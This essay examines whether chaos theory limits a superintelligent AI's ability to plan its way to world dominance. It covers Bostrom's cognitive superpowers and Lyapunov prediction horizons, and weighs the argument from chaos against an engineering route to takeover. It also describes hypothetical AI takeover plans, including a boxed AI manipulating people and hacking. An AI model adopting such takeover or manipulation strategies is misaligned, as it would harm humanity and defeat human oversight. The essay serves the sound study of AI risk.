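# Whether the capabilities needed for decisive advantage run through chaotic domains

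## Decisive advantage, chaos and the limits of prediction

In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. This limits how far ahead anyone can forecast systems such as the weather, and writers on AI risk disagree about what it means for a machine far more capable than people. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits some abilities at any level of intelligence. Some people go further and conclude that a superhuman AI could not reliably plan its way to dominance, because war, politics, markets and ecosystems depend on details too small to measure. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits but denies that they would stop such a system from outsmarting humanity and taking over. Others answer that dominance could come mostly from building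 factories, synthesizing molecules, writing software and deploying hardware, and that these are largely predictable.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other powers large enough for one actor to achieve complete dominance over all others. An actor can hold such an advantage without using it. As a loose historical analogy, Bostrom writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage between 1945, when it built the atomic bomb, and 1949, when the Soviet Union had one too. The definition sets a high bar, since an AI could wreck civilization and perish in the process without dominating anyone.

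The term has since moved into policy debates, where the actor is often a state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses it to describe the position of a country whose advanced AI produces new weapons and defences. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Leads of that length are common. Bostrom looked at six Cold War technology races, from the fission bomb to missiles with multiple warheads, and found that the leader was one month to five years ahead of second place.

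How much a lead is worth depends on what its holder can do with it. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world:

- Intelligence amplification: improving its own intelligence, through AI programming and related research.
- Strategizing: forecasting and planning to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition.
- Social manipulation: modelling and persuading people, in order to recruit supporters, escape confinement or move a state to some course of action.
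- Hacking: exploiting flaws in computer systems to take computing power, money, infrastructure or military robots.
- Technology research: designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, for military force, surveillance or space travel.
- Economic productivity: doing intellectual work that earns money to spend on influence, services and hardware.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, as Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes for a reading group on his book.

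The six capabilities depend on prediction in different ways. Strategizing and social manipulation require forecasts of how people and institutions will respond, while technology research and hacking deal mainly with molecules, machines and code. Bostrom is unsure how far an AI could have some of these capabilities without the others. He can imagine a specialized engineering AI that simulates molecules, designs computers or weapons from them, and has no other skills. But he adds that such a system might need broad abilities to interpret requests, procure materials and deal with malfunctions.

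### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Modern work on chaos goes back to a 1963 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose simplified model of convection in a fluid behaved very differently after tiny changes to its starting state. Nothing random enters such a model. Each state has exactly one possible future. But two copies that start a small distance d₀ apart separate, on average, like this:

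d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which an error grows. Errors shrink if λ is negative and grow exponentially if it is positive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), a positive λ is the most popular definition of chaos among scientists.

Chaos requires folding as well as exponential growth in errors. Repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1 makes any initial error grow exponentially, but the number grows at the same rate, so the forecast stays as accurate in percentage terms as it was at the start. In a chaotic system, though, motion stays inside a bounded region, so paths that have moved apart fold back and mix with other paths. Eventually the error is as large as the system's whole range of possible states, and the forecast is worthless.

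The same equation shows how long this takes. Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of size D. Setting d(T) equal to D and solving for T gives

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(D / d₀)

If D is the error at which a detailed forecast becomes no better than historical averages, then T is the prediction horizon. Heninger and Johnson put the horizon for weather at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than a guess from the local climate record. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts it at two weeks.

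Better measurement helps so little because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error d₀. Making instruments ten times as precise adds 2.3/λ to the horizon. Another tenfold improvement adds the same amount, though it may be far harder to achieve. If a forecaster's initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable error, doubling the horizon requires reducing it to a millionth of the tolerable error. Weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this is the result of applying exponentially growing computing power to an exponentially harder problem.

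Better instruments don't change λ, which varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from a research group that studies the future of AI, collects some measurements. In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In a human brain during an epileptic seizure, it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The slow convection of rock in the Earth's mantle may well be chaotic too, but AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers it unlikely that errors there grow appreciably in under 100,000 years, which would be too slow to matter for any human plan.

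λ is also only an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an error that grows fourfold, then threefold, then shrinks to a third, then grows fourfold and twofold. Over the five steps it has grown 32 times, or twofold per step on average, yet at one of those steps the forecast got better. Someone who knows the system well can tell when to trust a forecast and when not to.

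### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a case simple enough to calculate by hand. Three round disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. A ball bounces among the disks at constant speed, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

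Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance db apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle, dθ, is at least db/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by 2dθ. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L·dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R)·db. With these dimensions 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. λ is therefore at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

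Now start with an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², about 244 million, and stands at 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball hits the next disk dead centre, the other misses it altogether. Other starting errors, at the same fivefold rate, give these horizons:

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
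| 0.1 mm | 3.4 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | 12.0 |
| 10⁻¹³ m (a thousandth of an atom) | 16.3 |

Improving measurement precision a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces. A further thousandfold improvement would add about 4.3 more.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit of precision for any technology, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which knowing position more precisely means knowing speed less precisely. This is too strict for a steel ball of about 80 grams. A rough calculation puts the quantum limit nearer 10⁻¹⁷ m, although heat and surface roughness would cause problems long before that. The correction hardly affects the argument, because the seven extra powers of ten add only ten bounces to the forecast. But this limit on prediction applies to a ball among the disks,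 and expert players mostly keep the ball away from them.

### Other reasons why forecasts fail

Forecasts can fail for reasons other than chaos, though people often use "chaotic" to mean "hard to predict". Greater intelligence helps much more with some of these other problems than with chaos.

Prediction is sometimes hard because data are missing. AI Impacts points out that earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure what is going on inside a fault. Where errors do not grow exponentially, better sensors improve predictions far more than they do in pinball.

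Sometimes the process is random. On the standard account of quantum mechanics, no earlier measurement can reveal when a radioactive atom will decay. Chaos is not itself random, but it can amplify randomness from elsewhere. Random motion at the atomic scale normally averages out before it affects anything visible, but in a chaotic system it may not.

Other problems are hard because they require too much computation. Chess players can see the whole position and no move depends on chance, but the game has far too many possible continuations for anyone to check them all. AI Impacts compares chess with tic-tac-toe and pinball. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw in tic-tac-toe, so a superhuman player could do no better. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human play, and machines have played better than the best humans since 1997. When a pinball bounces more than a few times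 before it returns to the flippers, neither a person nor a machine can plan the next move. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* counts hard sudoku puzzles as chaotic because they are mathematically equivalent to certain chaotic systems. For a planner, they pose the same kind of problem as chess, since all the data are on the page and enough computation finds the answer.

Finally, strategic unpredictability arises when other agents anticipate and counter one's forecasts or plans. Financial markets are the usual example. If someone discovers a pattern in prices and trades on it, the pattern tends to disappear, a property that AI Impacts calls "anti-inductive". Being cleverer than one's opponents helps here, unlike in weather forecasting, where there is no opponent to outwit. A trader who predicts prices better than others can profit until they catch up.

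Most hard cases mix several of these, so the bare label "chaotic" is a poor guide to how much a better forecaster would gain.

### Paths and statistics

The statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its path is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular day two months from now, but the town's climate records give a decent estimate of the odds. Forecasters also use odds within the prediction horizon, running a model many times from slightly different starting states and counting the outcomes. If it rains in 30% of the runs, they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

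Whether knowing the odds is enough depends on the plan. The owner of a solar farm can rely on averages because the farm needs a certain amount of sunshine over a year, but averages are not enough for a general who needs a clear sky on one particular morning next month.

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even statistical predictions can fail. In non-stationary chaos, the averages change unpredictably over time, so a long historical record can mislead. In multistable chaos, the system has several distinct patterns of behaviour, each with its own statistics, and the starting state determines which one appears. According to AI Impacts, experiments have found something similar in small networks of neurons, which can switch rapidly between two chaotic states with different statistics. Some patterns can remain predictable even so, such as how energy is spread across large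 and small eddies in a turbulent fluid. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed, but that it could not recover most of what the chaos has made unpredictable.

### Chaos in equations and in societies

Strictly speaking, all of this applies to equations. The Lyapunov exponent describes infinitely small errors over an infinitely long time, but in real systems both the errors and the time are finite. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of chaos, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists counterexamples to all the main candidates. It also warns that one can fit an exponential curve to any growing error, so a good fit is weak evidence of chaos. The case for chaos is stronger in fluids because physicists know the mechanisms that do the stretching and folding. Such mechanisms are hard to identify from a record of hog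 futures prices alone.

Evidence about whole societies is thinner still. Researchers at AI Impacts, who say they have little expertise in this area, found some of the clearest signs of chaos in road traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid. They are sceptical of studies that report chaos in financial markets, because chaos and noise look much alike in a system with so many variables. They suggest that asking whether history as a whole is chaotic amounts to asking whether a single person can have a lasting impact, and historians disagree about that.

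People who call war or politics chaotic usually use the word loosely. In this sense, a chaotic domain is an area of action whose outcomes over the planning period depend on small details that nobody can measure, whether or not anyone has shown chaos in the strict mathematical sense. This may well be true of a given war or election, but the claim doesn't include a value for λ, so nobody can use it to calculate how far ahead a general or minister could predict events.

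## The two arguments, premise by premise

Few people have written out the argument from chaos in full. Heninger and Johnson know the kind of plan it is meant to rule out mostly from conversation, and they describe one in a discussion of safety arguments for AI Impacts. In their example, an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. They call such a plan ridiculous because some step would depend on something nobody can predict, but they add that few people's worries rest on plans like this.

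### The argument from chaos

To rule out less fanciful plans, the argument needs four premises:

1. An actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage only by succeeding in war, politics, markets or ecosystems.
2. These are chaotic domains.
3. Their prediction horizons are shorter than the necessary plans.
4. Without prediction, nobody can succeed reliably.

Therefore no AI, however intelligent, could reliably plan its way to dominance.

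The conclusion is only that an AI could not reliably take over. It could still attempt a takeover and succeed by luck, and even a one-in-five chance of that would be alarming.

The first premise holds if every route to dominance includes at least one chaotic step, such as a war that the AI has to win. Showing that a domain is chaotic does not show that its horizon is too short, since politics might be unpredictable over ten years but fairly predictable over the three weeks that a particular plan takes. The last premise comes almost directly from the pinball essay, where Heninger writes that without prediction nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics reply that people control many things they cannot predict far ahead, by measuring and correcting as they go.

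### The engineering argument

The rival argument also has four premises:

1. There is at least one engineering route, meaning a path to dominance whose main steps are designing, making and deploying things, and not forecasting societies.
2. These steps are predictable enough to plan and test.
3. An AI far better at them than its rivals would gain a large margin, meaning strength well beyond what it needs to win, and so room to absorb bad luck.
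4. With a large margin, it could avoid or withstand whatever chaotic steps remain.

Therefore an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without long-range forecasts of war or politics.

Researchers at AI Impacts, who emphasise chaos, also provide some of the support for the second premise. They observe that designed objects tend not to be chaotic, because unpredictable behaviour makes design harder, and they expect any intelligent planner to prefer less chaotic plans. Fluids are the main exception. Engineers can't fully constrain a fluid's motion the way a track constrains a solid object, so they usually settle for reducing turbulence.

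The main objections to each argument deny different premises:

| Argument | Objection | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | An AI could win mainly by designing and building things | Dominance requires success in war, politics, markets or ecosystems |
| Chaos | The outcome depends on averages or trends, not on small details | These are chaotic domains |
| Chaos | A plan can look ahead a short way at a time, or rely on slow trends | Horizons are shorter than the necessary plans |
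| Chaos | Frequent correction can replace long forecasts | Nobody can succeed reliably without prediction |
| Engineering | Factories need permits, suppliers and protection, so politics comes in anyway | An engineering route exists |
| Engineering | Experiments are slow, data are scarce and some designs fail unexpectedly | Design, manufacture and deployment are predictable enough |
| Engineering | People will have powerful AI tools too | A better engineer gains a large margin |
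| Engineering | A rival can strike in ways that no amount of strength absorbs | A large margin makes the remaining chaos harmless |

The two arguments conflict less directly than they seem to. A weapons programme that ends in a war is mostly engineering, but the war is chaotic. Anyone who argues that an AI could gain a decisive advantage this way has to show either that it could avoid the war or that its lead would be large enough to win without predicting how the fighting would go.

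### Low ceilings on skill

Heninger and Johnson defend a narrower claim than the full argument from chaos. They question the assumption that a superintelligence would have "ample headroom" to outperform people in virtually every domain. This assumption comes partly from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Chaos prevents such a calculation because instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding and no system is perfectly isolated.

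If doing a task well depends on predicting a chaotic system far ahead, the task has a low skill ceiling, meaning that extra intelligence hardly improves performance beyond a certain point. Heninger and Johnson think that some important areas have such ceilings, but that there are undoubtedly many others where machines could do far better than people.

Their main example is human behaviour. A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating that person's brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked. According to AI Impacts, where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. The manipulator would then have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as human manipulators do. This is a weak limit, since some people are very persuasive using only rules of thumb. The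 researchers suggest looking at the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved as a rough test of how effective such manipulation could be, but they had not done so when they wrote.

The researchers qualify their conclusion in three ways. Many of the systems people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether, or when, they are chaotic. Even if a system is naturally chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant to the outcome they want. In some circumstances, they can also control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. The researchers therefore expect some systems to prove truly unpredictable, but fewer than are chaotic.

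These are large concessions. If it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, the premise that war and politics are chaotic needs its own evidence, because the pinball calculation is not enough to establish it. The other two concessions allow for success without prediction, at least sometimes.

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that nobody can model a complex dynamic system such as the human brain in a form that runs on a computer, and that AI equal to human intelligence is therefore impossible. The argument from chaos allows that superhuman AI could exist and concerns what it could do.

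### Diminishing returns at long horizons

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman come closest to defending the whole argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They distinguish between work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, and strategies that nobody can confidently evaluate until someone has carried them out. Engineers can test a bridge's stability before they build it, even though it has to stand for decades, but there is no comparable test for a company's ten-year plan.

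Barak and Edelman then ask how much skill it takes to predict events as well as possible at different distances into the future. The skill required rises at first, since more distant events require more data and better reasoning. But many realistic systems have a prediction horizon, past which simple rules that need only modest skill do as well as anything. The advantage of superior intelligence should therefore be greatest in a middle range. In weather forecasting, for example, large simulations are most useful from days to weeks ahead, and they think macroeconomic forecasting is similar. They use "chaotic" in the loose sense, though they consider sensitivity to initial conditions crucial.

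Barak and Edelman imagine a company run by an AI. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen for reasons that nobody can state without listing an enormous tree of moves and replies. An AI chief executive might choose a business strategy that is just as hard to explain, and the company would have to follow it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would work in the real world, where unexpected events keep disrupting long plans. They find more promise in an AI adviser that can explain how a decision would improve something measurable, such as market share.

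Their argument covers only some of the superpowers on Bostrom's list. They apply the point about chaos to strategizing. They are also sceptical about social manipulation, remarking that intelligence is of limited help in persuading a dog to give up a bone. But they agree that AI may excel at hacking, technology research and economic productivity, which they regard as the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers rather than leaders.

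The engineering argument relies on these skills. Barak and Edelman cannot appeal to chaos against an AI that tried to win by out-designing everyone, so they argue that the people opposing it would have AI engineers of their own.

### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive scores of Swedish men in various occupations as evidence about people. The scores come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which used military enlistment tests of men born between 1951 and 1980, nearly all of whom took them at 18 or 19. The average score is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.

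| Occupation | Mean cognitive score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

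Doctors outscore the heads of large firms, who earn about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that processing information quickly matters less in jobs with longer horizons. They argue that if this skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average.

The test can't check that figure directly because its highest score, 9, covers roughly the top 4% of men and doesn't distinguish the top 0.1% among them. Still, if most heads of large firms came from the top 0.1%, their average score would be close to 9, and it is 6.7. The data show that Swedish companies and voters don't choose their leaders mainly for this ability.

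These findings don't show that the ability stops helping leaders. Among heads of firms, the mean score rises with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7, even though running a larger firm presumably involves longer plans and more people. Dal Bó and colleagues find a similar pattern in politics, where ability rises from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. They consider mayors and members of parliament to be as strongly selected for ability as people in elite professions, but their measures include leadership potential and earning capacity as well as cognitive scores.

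That broader view of ability suggests another explanation for the gap between doctors and executives. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, combined Swedish data on executives' cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. Executives differed most from other skilled professions in noncognitive ability, and the median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three traits together. Pay rose almost in a straight line with these traits, which would be unexpected if their benefits levelled off. But the correlation was fairly low, and the researchers describe the traits as necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

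Some very able people may also not want to be executives. The news site Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and colleagues think many of the smartest workers may decide the money isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty. Barak and Edelman expect that if smarter executives were much better for companies, the high pay would already have attracted them.

AI Impacts makes a related criticism of the inference. If employers have to trade intelligence against something else executives need, such as charisma, the scores would look the same whether or not long horizons reduce the value of intelligence. Chaotic systems also do not necessarily require less skill, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them can be difficult, but the benefit of each further increase in intelligence declines. The researchers accept that the advantage of a superintelligence may be smaller than people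 expect, but see no reason to think it is close to zero.

Another problem is that the data cover a narrow range. Doctors and mayors differ by only 0.6 standard deviations, and both groups are human. That is very weak evidence about a system that reads everything, runs as thousands of copies and can keep working indefinitely.

### Growth, noise and timescales

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thinks Barak and Edelman misapply chaos theory. She explains that in many bounded systems, any spread of starting states eventually settles into the same stationary distribution, a fixed set of odds for where the system will be. By then no information about the starting state remains, as with weather beyond the forecast horizon.

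But resources and technology have no upper limit that matters here, because humanity is far from the physical limits. Economic output and technical knowledge have kept growing without settling around a fixed average. Kosoy concludes that an AI could have a real advantage in long-term planning.

Barak answered that one can split the world into a predictable component and a chaotic one, which amounts to noise in the long run. The predictable component may keep growing, but a fairly simple rule describes it best. He added that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise, and he pointed to theorems about functions of many yes-or-no inputs.

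In a standard example, an observer judges 101 random yes-or-no facts and gets each one wrong 1% of the time. If the observer then has to say whether the number of yeses is odd or even, the answer will be wrong more than 40% of the time, because a single mistake reverses it. The observer will be wrong only about 5% of the time when saying whether yes or no is in the majority. An elaborate plan in which every step must succeed resembles the odd-or-even case.

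Kosoy was not convinced that this applied to the world at large without a more rigorous argument. She replied that processes run on many timescales at once and influence one another. A fast process may settle into a state that then acts as a control on a slower one. A planner can decide where the slow processes should go and work backwards to what the fast ones should do in the short term.

Neither of them gave a model, but some arithmetic helps separate their claims. Suppose one actor's resources grow by 10% a year and a rival's by 3%. After 30 years, the faster one has pulled ahead by a factor of about seven. Now suppose luck also shifts the ratio between them at random, by about 10% up or down in a typical year. Over 30 years these shocks partly cancel, and typically add up to a factor of about 1.7. The faster actor would therefore almost certainly be ahead at the end, even though nobody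 could forecast the luck in any single year.

Barak is right that forecasting this outcome takes no great intelligence, but the leader's advantage comes from growing faster rather than forecasting better. His answer therefore shows that elaborate predictions have limited value, but it doesn't show that superior intelligence has little value over long periods. However, the example leaves out rivals, who could copy the leader's technology or attack while the gap was still small.

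### Chaos as one limit among several

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks a more general question: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and over what period? Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence achieves little when something else is in short supply. He lists five things that can hold it back:

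- The speed of the outside world: cells grow and machines run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are chaotic or otherwise unpredictable, so even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
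- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments slow things down.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Only intrinsic complexity is about chaos. Amodei suspects that economies have some of it too, and that people have to manage them in a mostly decentralized way. He also reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now know enough about consumers to do better centrally.

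Slow experiments and missing data are more of a problem for the engineering argument. A factory can be entirely predictable and still take years to build, which gives rivals time to respond. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by building better instruments when data are lacking, but not to get around physical laws. His essay is about the benefits of AI, and he mostly assumes that AI respects human constraints, which an AI seeking dominance might not do.

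Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reach a similar view in *From AGI to ASI*. They describe a superintelligence as neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Measurements have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control. Where simulations of weather, organisms, economies or societies are not accurate enough, even a superintelligence has to run its experiments in real time. Yet they define superintelligence as a system that could reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. They warn that a list of fundamental limits doesn't easily settle whether any particular feat is possible.

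### Would the argument rule out human achievement?

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* raises the objection that arguments of this kind prove too much. The argument is that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, then planning can achieve only so much and superintelligence is impossible. The same reasoning would equally show that humans are impossible, but humans exist and have achieved a great deal.

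This is a good reply to anyone who claims that chaos makes superintelligence impossible, but Heninger and Johnson don't claim that, and it isn't part of the four-premise argument. Applied to humans, that argument's conclusion is that no group could reliably plan its way to complete dominance over all others. That may well be true, since many groups have tried and none has succeeded.

The objection is stronger against the premise that nobody can succeed reliably without prediction. In 1961 the United States set a goal of putting people on the Moon by the end of the decade. It succeeded, although nobody could have forecast the politics of the next eight years, including the assassination of the president who had set the goal. One success doesn't prove reliability, but it does show that a long project can survive an unpredictable world if it has money to spare and engineers who can fix problems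 as they arise. Humanity's dominance over other large animals is a more uncomfortable example. People achieved it without planning it or being able to forecast ecosystems.

A defender of the argument from chaos could answer that humans have already found most of the world's exploitable regularities, leaving little for a superintelligence except noise. The essay argues that this is very hard to show, because the claim would have to be weak enough to allow for continued human progress yet strong enough to rule out every way of avoiding or altering the chaotic systems.

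Recent results count against it in some fields. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Evidently there was still much to discover in mathematics and software, and neither result required forecasting a war or an election.

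## Prediction and control are different abilities

The premise that nobody can succeed reliably without prediction rests mainly on Heninger's pinball essay. Critics mostly accept its calculation that errors grow at least fivefold per bounce, but they deny that this limits how well anyone can play.

### How experts play pinball

Heninger anticipates this objection near the end of the essay, where he asks how some people become much better than others at an unpredictable game. His answer comes from professional pinball. Professionals catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the chaotic parts of the table because a ball coming out of them may fall straight between the flippers, where no player can save it. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game". Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and he guesses that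 the designers added this to restore the chaos.

Heninger thinks this confirms that chaos limits ability, since good players have to work where the world is more predictable. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, replied that it refutes the essay, because Heninger set out to show that chaos limits skill at pinball, then conceded that skilled humans can keep scoring. Gwern argues that the conclusion about skill would have been the same if the answer had been 13 bounces, or 1,200, because the calculation describes a ball on a table with no player. Gwern has also claimed that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue.

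The two are partly talking about different tasks. There is a low limit on how well a player can keep the ball among the disks, and Gwern offers no way for a player with only flippers to raise it. The limit on scoring points is much higher. So a person may still be able to do consistently well in a system when part of it is unpredictable. But pinball machines have flippers and ramps that bring the ball back, and other domains may have no equivalent.

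Another reader objected that the experts were avoiding the chaos rather than controlling it. Gwern answered that control usually means avoiding chaos, since it is foolish to get into situations only a genius could survive. He also listed nine ways to get a high score by cheating, such as steering a magnetic ball from outside the machine or opening the back and reprogramming it.

### Fast correction in place of long forecasts

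Gwern claims more generally that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very quickly can manage with crude predictions and weak interventions, because the system never strays far from its target. A slow controller needs better predictions or stronger interventions.

His example is the tokamak, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The plasma is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if left alone. The systems that control it are very fast but not especially sophisticated. Kapitza's pendulum is even simpler. The rapid vibration of its pivot keeps it balanced upside down without a sensor or a forecast.

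Heninger's calculation applies to an open-loop plan, which someone makes in advance from forecasts and doesn't correct along the way. Gwern's examples mostly involve closed-loop control, which means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting errors before they grow. The imaginary AI that starts a chain of events with one remark and ends up with nanofactories has an open-loop plan, but it would be using closed-loop control if it checked on progress every hour and changed its instructions.

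### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Gwern traces the idea of controlling what one cannot predict to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was thinking of the weather. A practical method came much later, in *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990), which showed how to make chaotic motion regular with very small adjustments.

They start from the fact that chaotic motion typically contains infinitely many repeating cycles, all of them unstable. The system passes close to each cycle from time to time but soon drifts away. A controller can hold it on one of them as follows:

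1. Record the system's behaviour and look for cycles that it almost repeats. This takes a series of measurements but no equations.
2. Choose the cycle that gives the best performance.
3. Measure how fast errors grow near this cycle, and how the cycle shifts after a slight change to some setting, such as a voltage.
4. Wait for the system to wander close to the cycle.
5. Adjust the setting slightly on each pass, so that the next pass lands on a path leading back to the cycle.

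For example, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) produces a chaotic sequence, but 0.75 is a fixed point, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. Nearby numbers move away from it, and their difference from 0.75 roughly doubles and changes sign at each step. If x starts at 0.752, the next two values are about 0.746 and 0.758.

Now suppose a controller can change the multiplier, 4, by up to 1%. When x is 0.752, raising the multiplier to 4.0213 for one step makes the next value 0.74996. This shrinks the error from 0.002 to 0.00004, and even smaller adjustments will keep x near the fixed point. But a 1% adjustment only works when x is within about 0.004 of the fixed point, so the controller may have to wait a few hundred steps before it can act. It never needs to forecast more than one step ahead.

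Ott and colleagues tested the method on a standard two-variable chaotic system from 128 random starting points. Smaller permitted adjustments meant a longer wait before control took hold, roughly as their theory predicted. Noise mattered only when it was large enough to knock the system off its cycle, which set off a burst of chaos that lasted until control was restored. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists successes outside simulations with a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, fluid circulating in a heated loop and an oscillating chemical reaction.

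Ott and colleagues suggest that chaos can be an advantage. Small adjustments to a system with one stable cycle change it only slightly, but in a chaotic system they can select any of a large number of cycles. However, the controller can only choose among cycles the system already contains, and must wait for the system to come close to the chosen one. That is easy in a laboratory but may be impossible for someone facing a deadline or a rival.

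### How much information control needs

Control theorists have worked out how much a controller has to know. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study an error x that changes at each step n like this:

x(n+1) = a · x(n) + z(n) − u(n)

Here, a is the factor by which the error grows, z is new random noise and u is the controller's correction. By the data-rate theorem, feedback can keep the error within bounds if the sensor sends the controller more than log₂|a| bits per step on average, and fails if it sends fewer. Kostina and colleagues prove that if the sensor must choose from the same number of possible messages at every step, that number must be at least the whole-number part of a, plus one.

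For the pinball, a is about 5, so a controller needs about log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per bounce, or a choice of six messages if the number of messages is fixed.

Suppose the controller knows that the ball is somewhere in a strip 2 mm wide. After the next bounce, the strip is 10 mm wide. The sensor reports which sixth of the strip contains the ball, which narrows it to about 1.7 mm, and an actuator pushes the ball back towards its intended path. New disturbances can then add about 0.3 mm before the strip is as wide as it was at the start. If the sensor could only report which quarter of the strip contained the ball, the strip would still be 2.5 mm wide after the first report and would keep getting wider with each bounce.

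An open-loop forecast needs as much information as a controller, but needs all of it at the start. Forecasting 12 bounces takes about 28 bits, equivalent to measuring a position within a 2.4 cm range to the width of an atom. Forecasting 100 bounces would take about 232 bits, roughly the data in 29 typed letters, and would require a starting error below 10⁻⁷¹ m, which is far too small to measure. A controller also needs about 232 bits to guide the ball through 100 bounces, but it receives about 2.3 of them per bounce, from a sensor that never has to resolve anything much smaller than a millimetre.

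This calculation assumes an actuator that can push the ball as hard as necessary while it is between the disks. A magnet under the table might be able to do that, but flippers at the bottom can't. Each hit also multiplies the error by at least five, and by more if it is glancing. Still, the example shows that the 12-bounce limit depends on the player's equipment as well as on chaos.

Kostina and colleagues extend the result to feedback that arrives after a constant delay and to channels that lose a small fraction of messages. However, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that when a channel can garble any message, very large errors remain possible, and their probability falls only slowly with their size. A controller that relies on such a channel may therefore work well for a long time and then fail badly.

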